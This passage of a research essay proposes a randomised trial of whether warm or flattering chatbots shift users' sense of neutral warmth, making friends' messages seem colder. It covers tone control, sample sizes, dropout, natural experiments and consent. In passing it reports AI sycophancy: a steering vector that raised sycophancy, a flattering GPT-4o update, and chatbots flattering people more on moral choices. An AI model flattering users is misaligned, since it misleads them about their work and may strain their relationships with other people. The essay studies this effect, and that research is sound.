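To keep the content the same across tones, one model could list the points for each reply and a second could write them up in the assigned tone. The plain chatbot might write, "The argument works. The total in section two is wrong." The very warm one might write, "It's so lovely to see you back! The argument works. The total in section two is wrong, so let's sort it out together." Changing the tone with a steering vector, which alters the model's internal activity, wouldn't be enough by itself, because the one Kirk and colleagues used increased sycophancy along with warmth.

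Warmth and approval are hard to separate completely. "I loved reading this" expresses warmth but also implies that the draft is good. So raters who don't know the trial's purpose could guess what mark out of ten each reply implies, and the researchers could rewrite any pair whose marks differ.

Replies from the different versions should also be equally long. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coach people to exercise, and the empathetic version wrote longer replies and expressed empathy in every one. Participants in a pilot study found the unempathetic version more enjoyable, and some found all the versions friendly. A trial therefore has to check that people notice the intended difference in warmth.

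A control group with no chatbot should do the same writing without feedback and take the same tests, since the test messages could themselves affect the neutral point. Participants in any group may already use other chatbots. About a third of the British participants Kirk and colleagues recruited had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. A plain chatbot in the trial can't lower the neutral point much for someone who confides in a warm one every evening. Researchers should record this beforehand and ask participants to use their own chatbots only for factual questions during the trial.

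Everyone would judge the graded messages at the start and after two, four and eight weeks. The messages would be about drafts and problems the chatbot had never seen, so its opinion of them couldn't affect participants' judgments. The researchers would label each message as coming from a friend, a stranger or an AI, and rotate the labels so that every message appeared with each one. Participants could enrol with a friend who agreed to send some of the messages, which would be more convincing than asking participants to imagine a friend.

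Researchers should fit a separate curve for each label. When people think AI helped write a message, they treat the message as weaker evidence about the sender, so thanks seem less warm and blame seems less cold. An AI label might therefore flatten the curve (lower k) without moving N.

After eight weeks, half of each chatbot group would stop using chatbots for feedback and the other half would continue. Tests a day, a week and a month later would show how fast any shift disappears. Participants would also record how many comments they get from people, because a raised neutral point should fall only as they hear ordinary remarks.

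### Which result would favour which account

| Account | Messages from people | Messages labelled as AI | Vignettes, prices and behaviour | During the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared neutral point rises | Sound colder | Sound colder | People's messages please her less | Recovery as people speak to her |
| Label shift | Sound colder | Sound colder | No change in feeling | Depends on how fast she relearns the words |
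| Assimilation | Sound warmer | Sound warmer | People's messages may please her more | They sound less warm again |
| Separate scales | No change | Sound colder | No change for people's messages | Only AI messages recover |
| Habituation to the chatbot | No change | Warm and cold ones both affect her less | No change for people's messages | Recovery with rest alone |

If the warmest messages lost the most perceived warmth, that would favour range-frequency theory over adaptation-level theory as an account of the neutral point. Another group could test range-frequency theory more directly by using a plain chatbot that gives one lavish compliment in the first week. If messages from people sounded much colder to this group even a month later, the likely reason would be that the compliment had raised the top of their range.

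If contrast in some people cancelled out assimilation in others, changes in N should still vary more from person to person in the very warm group than in the plain one.

### How many people the trial needs

Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of d = 0.20, so a trial should be able to detect an effect at least that small. For a comparison of two groups of equal size,

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

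The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people per group, or about 1,570 for four groups. If the researchers treat three comparisons as equally important and tighten the threshold to 1.7% for each, they need about 520 per group.

Smaller trials would usually miss the effect. Shi and colleagues designed their study of five-minute conversations to detect an effect of d = 0.5, which requires only 64 people per condition. With groups of that size, a true effect of d = 0.2 would be statistically significant about one time in five.

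If neutral points vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 on the message scale, d = 0.2 is a shift of 0.2 points. With the numbers in the ten-remark example, adaptation-level theory predicts a shift that large once the chatbot accounts for just over 4% of the feedback that counts. A trial with 390 people per group and an observed difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.14. That result could count against the larger shifts the theory predicts for heavy users, provided the participants got about the same share of their feedback from the chatbot as heavy users do.

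Some participants will also drop out. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of participants with a chatbot didn't finish every session, and 10% of those without one missed a survey. At a dropout rate of 15.7%, researchers would have to enrol about 465 people per group to keep 390. The month-long ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues analysed kept only 981 of its 2,539 participants. At that rate, each group would need about 1,020 people.

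If different kinds of people drop out of each group, the comparison can be biased, and enrolling more people doesn't fix this. For example, people who most want warmth might give up on the plain chatbot, leaving those who don't mind a blunt colleague. Researchers should therefore invite everyone to the final test, including people who have stopped using their chatbot.

Testing people at the start reduces the number needed, because it accounts for some of the differences between them. If the correlation between first and last scores is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.6, the trial would need about 250 people per group instead of 390. Averaging all three later tests would reduce this to about 150, but only if the effect is equally large at every test. If the effect grew from 0.05 at two weeks to 0.10 at four and 0.20 at eight, the average would be about 0.12 and the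 trial would need about 430. Since the shift may build up slowly, the eight-week test should be the main one.

An imprecise test further increases the number of people needed. With a standard error of 0.41 for each person's N, the simple comparison would need about 17% more people, and with 0.26 about 7% more. Testing whether isolated people are affected more would require a much larger study. If half of the participants were isolated, detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else would take about four times as many people.

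### Measuring it in daily life

A trial that uses prepared messages could miss what happens with real friends. Researchers could also ask participants, in a short phone survey soon after a conversation, what the other person said and whether it felt warm or cold. Raters who don't know which chatbot the participant has would grade each remark, and the researchers could fit the same curve to these real exchanges. Asking soon matters because people later remember contrasts they didn't feel, as Novemsky and Ratner found.

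These reports would still depend on which remarks people choose to mention. If a warm chatbot makes a user notice slights more, she may report more of them and leave out the compliments. Asking about the most recent exchange, whatever it was, would reduce this problem.

Researchers could also look for a shift in her own writing. If "good" has weakened for her, she may write "really good" more often in messages to friends than she did before she used a chatbot. But she may also do so because she has picked up the chatbot's style or pasted in its words. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of "good" that comes with an intensifier takes about 1,100 uses of the word in each period, even if every use is independent of the others. Most people don't write it that often, so researchers would have to combine many users. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether her friends' messages please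 her less, because it would measure only her choice of words.

Developers sometimes change a chatbot's tone for millions of people at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Researchers can use such a change as a natural experiment by comparing people whose chatbot changed with people who used a different one:

effect = (after − before, changed chatbot) − (after − before, other chatbot)

Suppose a chatbot's tone becomes less warm, and its users' ratings of messages from friends rise from 5.4 to 5.6, while ratings by users of another chatbot rise from 5.5 to 5.6. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.1. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That could be false if news stories about flattery affect one group more than the other, or if some users leave because they dislike the new tone.

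The surveys also have to start before the change, which outsiders can rarely predict. A panel of chatbot users who judged the same few messages every month would solve that problem. The flattering GPT-4o update lasted only days, so researchers could have used it to detect a fast shift but not a slow one. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than tone, so a shift after that switch could not be attributed to tone alone. The best natural experiment would be an update that changed only tone, which the company released to randomly chosen users first.

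### Confounds, guessing and consent

The topic of a conversation could distort any of these comparisons, because chatbots flatter people more about moral choices than about chemistry. Assigning topics at random helps but doesn't fully control what people talk about. In the trial that Shi and colleagues analysed, their classifier labelled only 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support. Researchers should check what people talked about and compare tones within each topic.

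People who already prefer AI may also respond differently, as they did in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so a trial should record that preference before assigning anyone to a group. Outside a trial, different users may have told the same model to be blunt or to act like a best friend. Field researchers therefore need the custom settings or samples of the replies, because they can't infer the tone from the model's name.

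Participants who talk to a gushing chatbot for weeks and then have to say whether a friend's message is cold could easily guess what the researchers expect. Adding other tasks, such as judging whether the messages are clear or polite, would make the purpose less obvious. At the end, researchers should ask what people thought the trial was about and check whether the effect appears only in those who guessed. Asking people directly whether their standards changed could be revealing, but this should also wait until the very end, because anyone who hears the question before a test knows what the test is for. For example, the interviewers in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of motivational health messages, asked, "Did your standards for 'good enough'-messages change as the study went on?"

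Hiding the purpose makes consent harder. Researchers can warn people beforehand that the chatbot may affect how they feel about conversations with others, explain the details afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. Friends whose remarks appear in the phone surveys haven't agreed to take part. An app could grade each remark on the participant's phone and send the researchers only the score, but then they couldn't check the grading.

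If the hypothesis is right, the trial could also harm participants' friendships for a while. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm in every conversation, but participants used it only for technical problems. Such a button might miss this kind of harm, because a user whose sister has begun to sound cold may blame her sister. Researchers could instead track satisfaction with friends in the regular surveys and stop the very warm condition if satisfaction falls too far.

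People who hear little from anyone else are likely to be affected most, and a worse friendship would also matter most to them. It may be safer to study them without making any chatbot warmer. Researchers could recruit people who already get most of their comfort from a warm chatbot and, with their consent, gradually cool its tone for a random half. If the chatbot had raised the level of warmth they hear as neutral, their friends' messages should gradually start to sound warmer. Some would miss the old tone, so they should be able to have it back whenever they ask.
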